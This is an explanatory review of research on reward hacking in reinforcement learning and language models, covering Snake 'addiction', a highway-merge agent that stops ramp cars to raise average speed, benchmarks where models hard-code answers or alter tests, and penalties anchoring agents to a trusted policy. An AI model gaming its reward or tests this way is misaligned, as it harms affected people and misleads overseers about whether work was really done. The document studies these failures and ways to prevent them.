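*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that use no probabilities, only a map of which states can follow which. The shields can adapt while the agent is running if a user adds a rule or a part of the robot fails. The user can also adjust how strongly the shield steers the agent towards places it has to keep visiting, such as a charging station. But without probabilities, a shield cannot distinguish a 2% risk from a 20% risk, so this approach is best suited to rules that the agent can always follow.

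For small grid environments, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from the environment with a single command. It can do this because the environment's code already contains all the rules. Outside a simulator, the agent may not know exactly which state it is in. The method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) therefore chooses allowed actions for a set of states the agent might be in, but someone must still describe mathematically how the safety-relevant part of the environment works.

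## What do Snake and traffic simulations show about agents that exploit their reward?

Most of the penalties and shields described so far pushed agents towards behaviour that the reward already favoured. Reward hacking is harder to prevent because the agent gets more reward by misbehaving. The clearest example in these environments is a simulated highway merge, where agents with larger neural networks raised average traffic speed by stopping cars on the ramp. An earlier experiment, which added a "drug" to Snake, is much weaker evidence of reward hacking.

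### A drug in Snake

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) uses a version of Snake with two kinds of food, an ordinary seed and a drug. The seed gives a reward of r and lengthens the snake by one cell. The drug gives k times that reward but lengthens the snake by u cells, which makes it harder to steer. All other moves give no reward.

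They call an agent addicted if two conditions hold. The drug must leave the snake with worse prospects than a seed would, and the agent must still value the drug more highly. If V(seed) and V(drug) are the values of the states that follow, the second condition is

kr + γV(drug) > r + γV(seed)

or, rearranged,

(k − 1)r > γ(V(seed) − V(drug))

The left side is the extra reward the drug pays now, and the right side is the discounted loss later.

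To find a value of k that guarantees this, Behzadan and colleagues assume the largest possible loss. On a board of n by n cells, a snake of initial length L can eat at most n² − L seeds, so its future is worth at most r(n² − L). If the drug destroyed all of that, the agent would still prefer it whenever

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

They also require k/u to be less than 1, so that the drug gives less reward than seeds do per cell of the board used up.

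The experiments used an 8-by-8 board, a snake of length 4, 20 points per seed and a discount factor of 0.9. The agents learned by Q-learning with a plain table. Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times in each of three settings:

| Setting | k | u | (k − 1)/γ, which should exceed 60 | k/u, which should be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
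| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.56 | 0.75 |

The paper describes the strong drug as meeting both conditions, but the drug falls far short of the first. To meet it with these settings, k would have to exceed 55.

This mistake matters less than it might seem because the condition is much stricter than necessary. It counts all future seeds at full value, whereas the agent discounts them. If a snake could eat a seed every five moves forever, all those later seeds would together be worth only about 29 points when it chose whether to eat a drug. The strong drug gives 100 points more than a seed, so eating it would increase the agent's discounted reward even if the snake died on the next move. The weak drug gives only 10 points more, so eating it would increase that reward only if it reduced the discounted value of later seeds by less than about a third.

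An agent that had learned these values well should therefore have sought out the strong drug. The results do not clearly show that it did. Agents in both drug settings ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 published version that the difference was not significant. An agent that could not tell the two apart would also eat roughly equal numbers of each. Agents in the strong-drug setting also ate fewer than two drugs per game on average during training, since their average reward stayed below 200 points per game and each strong drug is worth 120.

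The baseline agents earned considerably more reward and ate far more seeds than the agents in the other settings. Distraction by the drug may not explain the whole gap, because the other agents also played a harder game. A snake that ran into a drug by accident grew by four or eight cells in their settings but did not grow in the baseline. A fourth setting, with a drug that lengthened the snake but gave no reward, would have shown how much of the gap came from this extra difficulty.

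### Is "addiction" the right word?

Behzadan and colleagues based their analysis on Redish's 2004 model of human addiction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an estimate stops changing once it correctly predicts the reward. In Redish's model, a drug produces a positive prediction error however high the estimate already is, so the estimate keeps rising. But the drug in Snake gives a fixed reward, which Q-learning can learn to predict, so the experiment leaves out the feature that made Redish's model a model of addiction.

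Evidence from rats also conflicts with the biological theory. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had learned to associate one sound with an opioid and another with sugar. The theory predicts a stronger response to the opioid sound, but the same neurons responded about equally to both sounds.

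A looser definition of addiction does not fit much better. Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, describe addiction as compulsively repeating an action despite its adverse consequences. They point out that an agent that heavily discounts the future may be acting optimally by its own standards when it ignores later harm. This explanation leaves out the inability to stop that often characterises addiction. The Snake agent's use of the strong drug is probably such a case.

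Their own simulation comes closer. One option gives 1 point, while another gives 10 but leads into a long stretch of penalties that is hard to escape. The agents soon chose one option almost exclusively. Some settled on the second because they had not learned its full consequences, although the first would have earned them more points.

Behzadan and colleagues also describe the drug-taking as *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves that word for agents that interfere with how their reward is computed or observed. The snake can do neither, so "short-sightedness" seems a better description. The drug resembles the whisky in the whisky and gold gridworld, which also gives an immediate reward and causes trouble later.

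### Stopping cars to raise the average speed

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied a clearer conflict between a proxy reward and a true reward. Its highway simulation extends SUMO, the simulator behind Traffic Control, but has no traffic lights. Cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and brake when too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. It observes only those cars and the ones directly ahead of and behind them.

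The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed, which seems similar. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped an autonomous car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, but everyone behind the stopped car was stuck.

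A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each with 600 metres to travel, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds.

| | The ramp cars merge | The agent stops the ramp cars |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed** | **19.5 m/s** | **22.5 m/s** |
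| Travel time of each highway car | 30 s | 24 s |
| Travel time of each ramp car | 40 s | At least 300 s |
| **Average travel time** | **31 s** | **At least 51.6 s** |

The average speed rises because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars. However long a car stays stopped, it can lower the average only by the speed it would have had, but its travel time keeps growing. In this example, stopping the ramp cars does more harm than good once their travel time exceeds 94 seconds.

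The traffic-light agent in Vidali's code could not gain from this trick, because it loses reward for every second that a car stands still. One reward can therefore be much easier to exploit than another, even if both seem to measure congestion.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

Pan and colleagues divide faulty rewards into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A city might care about both commute times and hard acceleration, which increases emissions, but penalise acceleration too little.
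- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of what matters. If a city measures speed only on highways, an agent could improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

They tested nine proxies in four environments, where agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flew a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or chose insulin doses for a diabetes patient. Five proxies led to a lower true reward as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly.

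| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
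| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of financial cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Three of the four wrong concepts did harm, compared with one of the four wrong weights. These are too few cases to show that one kind of fault is more dangerous, particularly since severity also matters. A weight that is slightly too low may be harmless, while one close to zero amounts to leaving something out. The researchers chose which faults to build in, so the total of five harmful faults out of nine does not indicate how often faulty rewards cause harm in general.

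Whether some of these cases count as harmful also depends on whose interests the true reward represents. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. Many patients would be happy with that. The merging example is less debatable, since hardly anyone would want an agent to leave drivers stuck on a ramp.

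### How capability affected the result

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability in four ways. They changed the size of its network and the length of its training. In the traffic simulation, they also rounded the agent's accelerations to different levels of precision, which limited how precisely it could drive. In the epidemic simulation, they changed the share of the population tested for infection, which affected how accurately the agent could observe the outbreak.

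More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, but sometimes only the true reward clearly changed. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing in the epidemic simulation tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy reward. In these two experiments, the agents may have earned a similar proxy reward in a different way that was worse for people.

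The sudden changes, which Pan and colleagues call *phase transitions*, are easiest to understand in the merging simulation. The agent has two different strategies, merging and stopping, and a compromise would probably gain it little, since a car that merges very slowly would hold up the highway even more. Once a network is large enough to learn that stopping yields a higher proxy reward, its behaviour can switch completely. The proxy reward may then rise only modestly, as in the example above, while the true reward drops sharply.

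Testing small agents before building larger ones would not reveal this problem, because the small agents merge normally. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detecting unusual policies as a separate task and tested several simple detectors. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines another possible remedy, keeping the agent close to a policy that people already accept.

The size at which the switch happened is unlikely to carry over to other settings, because it presumably depends on the number of cars, how hard merging is and how the agent trains. An exploit can also be easier to learn than the intended behaviour, as it probably was in the boat race gridworld. A weak agent would find that exploit first, and a stronger one might be more likely to complete the race.

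### When the proxy did no harm

The second Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. The two rewards rose together as the networks got larger, even though players normally raise the score by shooting enemies. Larger networks steered better and survived much longer, and the plane scored points by passing checkpoints along the way. A proxy that seems to conflict with the true reward may do little damage if the skills it rewards are also useful for the real goal.

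Some agents found another way to earn the proxy reward, by exploiting a bug in the simulator. The bug could halt the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so the plane stayed safe without firing a shot. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes bugs in training environments among the flaws that reinforcement learning agents have learned to exploit. Fixing the simulator would remove this exploit, and a real plane could not hover in this way. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented the merging exploit, however, because a real autonomous car could stop on a ramp.

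The other Riverraid result is less clear than it appears in the table. Pan and colleagues count as harmless the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But in their experiment on training time, with a similarly flawed proxy in the same game, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell as training continued. Counting this case would raise the total from five to six out of nine. This case also shows that a proxy can seem harmless when researchers vary one kind of capability and do harm when they vary another.

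### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Later studies have mostly examined this question in language models, with mixed results. Comparisons of released models are hard to interpret because the models differ in training as well as ability. How a study measures hacking can also affect the trend it finds.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. This measure counts only successful cheating, so it would miss a weak model that tried to cheat and failed.

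*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It compared how well each model's software did on tests the model could see and on hidden tests that combined the same features, and the gap was smaller for stronger models. But a weak model can fail the hidden tests because it is bad at building large programs, so some of the gap probably reflects lack of skill rather than exploitation.

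In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for hard-coded answers and altered test files, which are less likely to be honest mistakes. They found no significant trend in hacking over time across all the models, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones tended to hack less. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

How often an agent exploits its reward may depend more on its training than on its ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their training after the base model also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap.

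Experiments that train models of different sizes on the same faulty reward provide better evidence, but they also disagree:

| | Faulty reward | Share of hacked answers, by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | Passing an incomplete set of programming tests | 8% at 1.5 billion, 48% at 7 billion, 65% at 14 billion |
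| Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | Giving answers about images in a form that favoured refusing | 42.6% at 2 billion, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion, 18.3% at 32 billion |

The difficulty of the exploit could explain the difference. In the programming experiment, one exploit was to return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. This takes some programming knowledge, so a small model may never discover it. Refusing to answer, as in the experiment with images, is easy for a model of any size, so extra ability is more useful for answering properly. The merging simulation resembles the programming experiment in this respect, and the boat race resembles the one with images. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains untested. Size made less difference in text versions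 of the gridworlds, where Çağatan and Zhao found that reward hacking persisted in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Larger models were not safe in the experiment with images either. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were still worse than the model's answers before reinforcement learning. The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. When Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

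*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this more directly by varying how much reward models could get without hacking. The models solved problems properly for a while before returning to hacking. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers counted towards learning, both models returned to it sooner. An agent's ability therefore matters partly because it determines how much reward the agent can get without hacking.

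When hacking takes over also depends partly on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models on programming problems in 325 runs and recorded when at least half of the attempts were hacks. This point varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and even between repeated runs with the same settings. Models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

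Such changes may still be predictable within one environment. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to ten runs of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when reward hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five runs of the larger model. The method requires earlier runs on the same set of problems, so predicting when a merging agent would begin stopping cars would have required earlier runs in which other agents did so.

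## Does staying close to a trusted policy prevent reward hacking?

In the merging simulation, the reward-hacking agents stopped for good on the highway ramp, which human drivers almost never do. This suggests training the agent on the proxy reward but penalising it for departing from a policy that people already accept, so that nobody has to foresee the exploit. In the main study of this approach, the best penalties prevented reward hacking in all five test environments. In two of them, however, penalising differences in the choice of action brought no clear improvement over the accepted policy, and the penalty had to be based on the situations the agent ended up in.

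### When a proxy counts as reasonable

The 2025 version of *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy* that designers choose, such as a standard model of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. For example, a traffic engineer might pick average speed because, with ordinary drivers on the road, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

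The correlation requirement rules out rewards nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy also sets the threshold for harm, so a mediocre agent that still does better than human drivers is not reward hacking. The proxy can be completely wrong about situations the base policy never reaches, which is often where the exploits are.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter test. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each is worth 1 point of true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward.

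But suppose the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the attic with probability one half and never cleans any other room, it earns an average of 0.5 points on both rewards. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though it is worse on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies count, including random ones, a proxy passes their test only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

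They call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because training may never produce the policies that make a proxy hackable. Almost every practical proxy counts as hackable under it, so the definition cannot separate sensible proxies from bad ones. It still implies that designers have to limit which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, for example by penalising it for leaving the base policy.

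The looser definition also fails when the true reward never varies under the base policy. In the boat race gridworld, for example, a base policy that always sails clockwise earns exactly 1 point of true reward at every step. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the definition cannot classify the proxy, even though trained agents went back and forth instead of racing. A base policy that sometimes makes mistakes would avoid this problem.

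### Similar choices, different situations

The simplest way to measure how far an agent has strayed from the base policy is to compare their choices in each state. Developers of language models commonly do this when they train on human feedback, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

But small differences at each step can add up. Suppose one action leaves a car stuck for the rest of the run. The base policy takes this action 0.1% of the time and the new policy 1% of the time, so they differ by less than one percentage point at every step. After 300 steps, the car is still moving in 74% of runs under the base policy but only 5% under the new one.

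Laidlaw and colleagues show something similar in the insulin simulation, where a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counts the cost of treatment. At each step its choices look much like the base policy's, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

They therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted to count for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy. So two policies with the same occupancy measure must earn the same true reward, even if nobody knows what that reward is.

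A penalty on differences in action choices gives no such guarantee. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment, similar to the stuck-car example, where the proxy reward minus the penalty rises while the true reward falls. Their proof covers KL divergence and a broad family of similar measures.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares two occupancy measures using the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the squared difference between the two occupancies at each state-action pair, divided by the base policy's occupancy at that pair and summed over all pairs.

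Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends 10%. The chi-squared divergence is 0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99, or about 0.82. If the base policy instead stops only 0.01% of the time, the chi-squared divergence rises to about 100, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.14 to 0.60. Chi-squared is therefore far more sensitive to behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

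If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, the theorem states that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. With a correlation of 0.6, √(1 − r²) is 0.8. For a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the guarantee depends on the divergence as follows:

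| Chi-squared divergence | Calculation | Lower bound on the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2 − 0.8 × 2) / 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6.25 | (2 − 0.8 × 2.5) / 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | (2 − 0.8 × 3) / 0.6 | −0.67 |

At a divergence of 9, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, and the true reward could be lower than the base policy's. The table starts at 4 because the proxy gain can never exceed the square root of the divergence, so a gain of 2 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 4.

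Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

At a divergence of 4, this bound guarantees a gain of 1.2, while the original guarantees 0.67. Both reach zero at a divergence of 6.25, so they guarantee an improvement over the same range, but the original understates how large it must be.

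To apply the theorem, designers train the agent on the proxy reward minus λ√χ². In the theory, the penalty strength λ equals √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty. They could estimate r by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where better policies exist but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also does not apply if the agent does something the base policy never does, whether that is a useful new strategy or an exploit, because the divergence is then infinite.

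In large environments, a program cannot calculate the occupancies exactly. The training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore trains a second neural network to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The network's output gives an estimate of how many times as often the agent visits a pair as the base policy does. The higher this ratio, the more the program subtracts from the reward.

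### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the highway merge, with average speed as the proxy for commute time.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- **Glucose:** the proxy counts the cost of insulin, while the true reward reflects the patient's health. Pan and colleagues had used these two rewards the other way round.
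- **Tomato gridworld:** an agent has to water plants but can also make them all look watered.
- **Language model:** a small model of human preferences supplies the proxy reward, and a much larger one supplies the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better. For each type of penalty, it includes only the version and strength that did best.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
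|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |

The agents did better than the base policy in every environment with the best penalty, but worse in every environment without a penalty. In traffic control, their true reward without a penalty was 25 times as negative as the base policy's.

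The environments use different scales, so the percentages here are shares of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, the occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap and the action penalty closed 73%. The action penalty is much easier to calculate, but it did far less well in the other environments. It closed 18% of the gap in the gridworld, its improvement in the pandemic simulation was within the variation between seeds, and it did slightly worse than the base policy in the glucose simulation. The occupancy penalty closed 21% of the gap in the pandemic simulation and 86% in the glucose simulation. A researcher who tested only in traffic could therefore reasonably conclude that the action penalty was nearly as good as the occupancy penalty, and miss how much worse it did elsewhere.

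It is not clear why traffic was so forgiving. Shorter runs may be part of the reason, since they give small differences less time to add up. In a later study with the same simulators, a traffic run lasted 300 steps and a glucose run 5,760. But a pandemic run lasted only 192, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

Researchers who tested only in Traffic would also have chosen the weaker occupancy penalty for the pandemic simulation. The simpler chi-squared penalty compares only the states that the policies visit, while the full version also compares their actions. In Traffic, the simpler version scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy, while the full version scored −1.15. In the pandemic simulation, the simpler version did better, with −10.68 against −11.17.

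The gridworld result warrants some caution because its base policy was easy to improve. Laidlaw and colleagues trained that policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its moves random, so an agent could improve on it just by dropping the random moves. The penalised agents also did better than the agent trained directly on the true reward, so that agent had not found the best policy.

For the language model, the two types of penalty are the same because each run ends after a single response. That left the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence. Their median scores were close, at 16.94 and 16.81, but chi-squared was more consistent across seeds. In comparisons judged by another language model, the trained model's answers beat the base model's 52% to 54% of the time for all five chi-squared seeds. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one seed ended in reward hacking.

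### Choosing the penalty and the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. In traffic, this choice mattered a lot. At a quarter of the best strength, the full occupancy penalty scored −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. At half the best strength, the median was a good −1.35, but the standard deviation was about 30, so at least one run must have scored far worse. At five times the best strength, the agents still scored −1.85, better than the base policy.

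A strong penalty, which these results suggest designers should choose if they are unsure, would have failed in the glucose simulation. Five times the best strength gave −113.3, much worse than the base policy's −72.6. In theory, a very strong penalty should keep the agent at the base policy. The most likely reasons for the shortfall are errors in the estimated divergence and unstable training.

The method also needs a decent base policy, since an agent that stays close to a bad policy will behave badly too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same four environments (all but the language model) with weaker base policies. The gridworld policy, for example, watered only some of the tomatoes. They found these policies too weak for any of the divergence penalties they considered to work well.

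Their alternative uses the base policy as a comparison instead of an anchor:

1. Train an agent on the current proxy reward.
2. Ask which of two runs is better, one by this agent and one by the base policy.
3. Learn a correction to the proxy from the answers, and start again. If the proxy favoured the wrong run, the program tries to lower the reward for the worse run before it raises the reward for the better one.

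Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the base policy in all four environments. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the base policy was an untrained network. But it needs many comparisons, and a program generated these from the true reward, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with human judgements. The experiments also used only three seeds. Traffic was again the exception, as the only environment where the method never had a statistically significant lead over every alternative.

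All of these studies rely on the same few simulators, so researchers may gradually tune their methods to those simulators. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also uses the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, but with two true rewards for each. This is an easy way to check that a method does not depend on one conflict between proxy and true reward.

### Treating the reward as uncertain

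Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. They also train the second network for longer, because they found that ORPO's agents still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never visited. In the same five environments, their agents had better worst-case scores than ORPO's and earned comparable true reward. However, their method optimises the worst-case score, so an improvement in it is weaker evidence of better behaviour than a clear rise in true reward would have been.

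Their method is practical because they choose the assumed correlation by the worst-case score, without using the true reward. They acknowledge there is still no principled way to find the best value. In the language-model test, they also tried combining several reward models, a common remedy for unreliable rewards, but this improved the true reward only slightly.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses no base policy. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and several annotators rate its reward. The agent then ranks actions by

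average estimated value / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where σₘ is the disagreement among the networks, σₕ is the disagreement among the annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. Suppose λ is 2 and the other weights are 0.5. An action with a value of 8 and disagreements of 2 and 4 gets a score of 8/7, or about 1.1. An action with a value of 5 and disagreements of 0.2 and 0 gets 5/1.2, or about 4.2, so the agent prefers it.

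Singha tested this on grids of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 cells and on two simulated walking robots, but not on traffic. The grids contained traps that raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. On the largest grid, the agent made 93.6% fewer visits to traps than a standard deep Q-learning agent. But the annotators were simulated, and Singha designed them to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement directly identified the exploit.

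The networks' own disagreement also helped. On the smallest grid, the ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting by the networks' disagreement alone reduced this to 4, and using both kinds of disagreement reduced it to almost zero. However, the agent that avoided traps may often have failed to reach the goal on the largest grid, where its average reward was only 1.23 although reaching the goal was worth 10 points.

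The formula would also cause trouble in Snake, where many values are negative. Dividing a negative number by 7 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. A move worth −60 with the same disagreements as in the first example would score about −8.6, higher than a move worth −10 with no disagreement. Carmel and Katz avoided this with a separate rule for negative rewards.

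The method also might not stop the merging exploit. Average speed is easy to measure, so once the networks had enough experience of stopped cars, they would probably all predict similarly high rewards for stopping them. Only disagreement among the annotators could then lower the score. If the annotators all agreed that blocking the ramp was terrible, their disagreement would be zero, and the formula would not lower the exploit's score.

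## Do findings from grid games hold for language-model agents?

Language models make several of the same mistakes in AI Safety Gridworlds as the agents of 2017, though sometimes only because they misread the map or because nobody told them the rules. The finding that carries over best to frontier models is that training on a faulty reward reinforces whatever exploit the model finds. The grids are a poor guide to how often frontier models cheat, and they contain no counterpart to misleading a user or attacking another organisation's computers.

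### Nine gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao turned all nine environments into small text maps, with one character for each cell. At every step the model read the map, wrote out its reasoning and chose up, down, left or right. They first tested four models without training them in the environments: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons at much greater length before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes per environment across five seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode.

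Çağatan and Zhao told each model which character it was, which moves it could make and what it had done in the last four steps. They did not explain the goal, the other symbols or the rewards, because the models may have been trained on descriptions of the gridworlds and could imitate safe behaviour from memory. They also argue that designers can rarely list everything an agent should avoid.

The table gives the average proxy reward followed by the average true reward in the five specification problems.

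| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen Instruct | Qwen Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
| Off-switch | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |
| Side effects | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
| Boat race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |
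| Tomato watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |

The boat race produced the clearest contrast. Over 50 steps, completing laps earns 25 points of proxy reward and 50 of true reward, while moving back and forth over one arrow earns the same proxy reward but no true reward. Qwen Thinking came close to perfect laps, but GPT-5-mini ended up oscillating between two cells. In the episode Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, the oscillation began after step 36, and the model continued even though it mentioned the oscillation in its written reasoning.

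However, GPT-5-mini also earned much less proxy reward than Qwen Thinking. Its true reward of 12.66 corresponds to about one and a half laps, so on average it made some progress but wasted many steps. This is closer to poor play that sometimes ended in a loop than to reward hacking. With more reasoning per step, its true reward rose to 21.2.

A good score can be just as misleading. In the off-switch environment, Qwen Thinking walked straight through the tile that can freeze the agent, as the designers want, and earned almost the maximum true reward of 42. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and that it took the shutdown to mean it had picked the item up. A model that understood the tile might have behaved differently.

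The whisky and gold scores may hide a similar problem. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87 points in this environment, which Çağatan and Zhao consider nearly solved. If the rewards match those in the version Gallego used, the safe route earns only 44 points, and an agent can earn more only by drinking the whisky. In that case, GPT-5-mini must often have drunk the whisky and still reached the goal, which would be very unlikely if the drink had made 90% of its later moves random.

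### Was it a test of guessing?

One objection is that a model cannot be blamed for missing a goal that nobody stated, and the results from the absent supervisor environment support it. The proxy reward leaves out the 30-point penalty for the forbidden tile in the half of episodes without a supervisor, so a model that always crosses the tile should have an average gap of 15 points between the proxy and true rewards. The four models had gaps of 13.5 to 17.1 points, and they preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. They had never learned that the tile was forbidden, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

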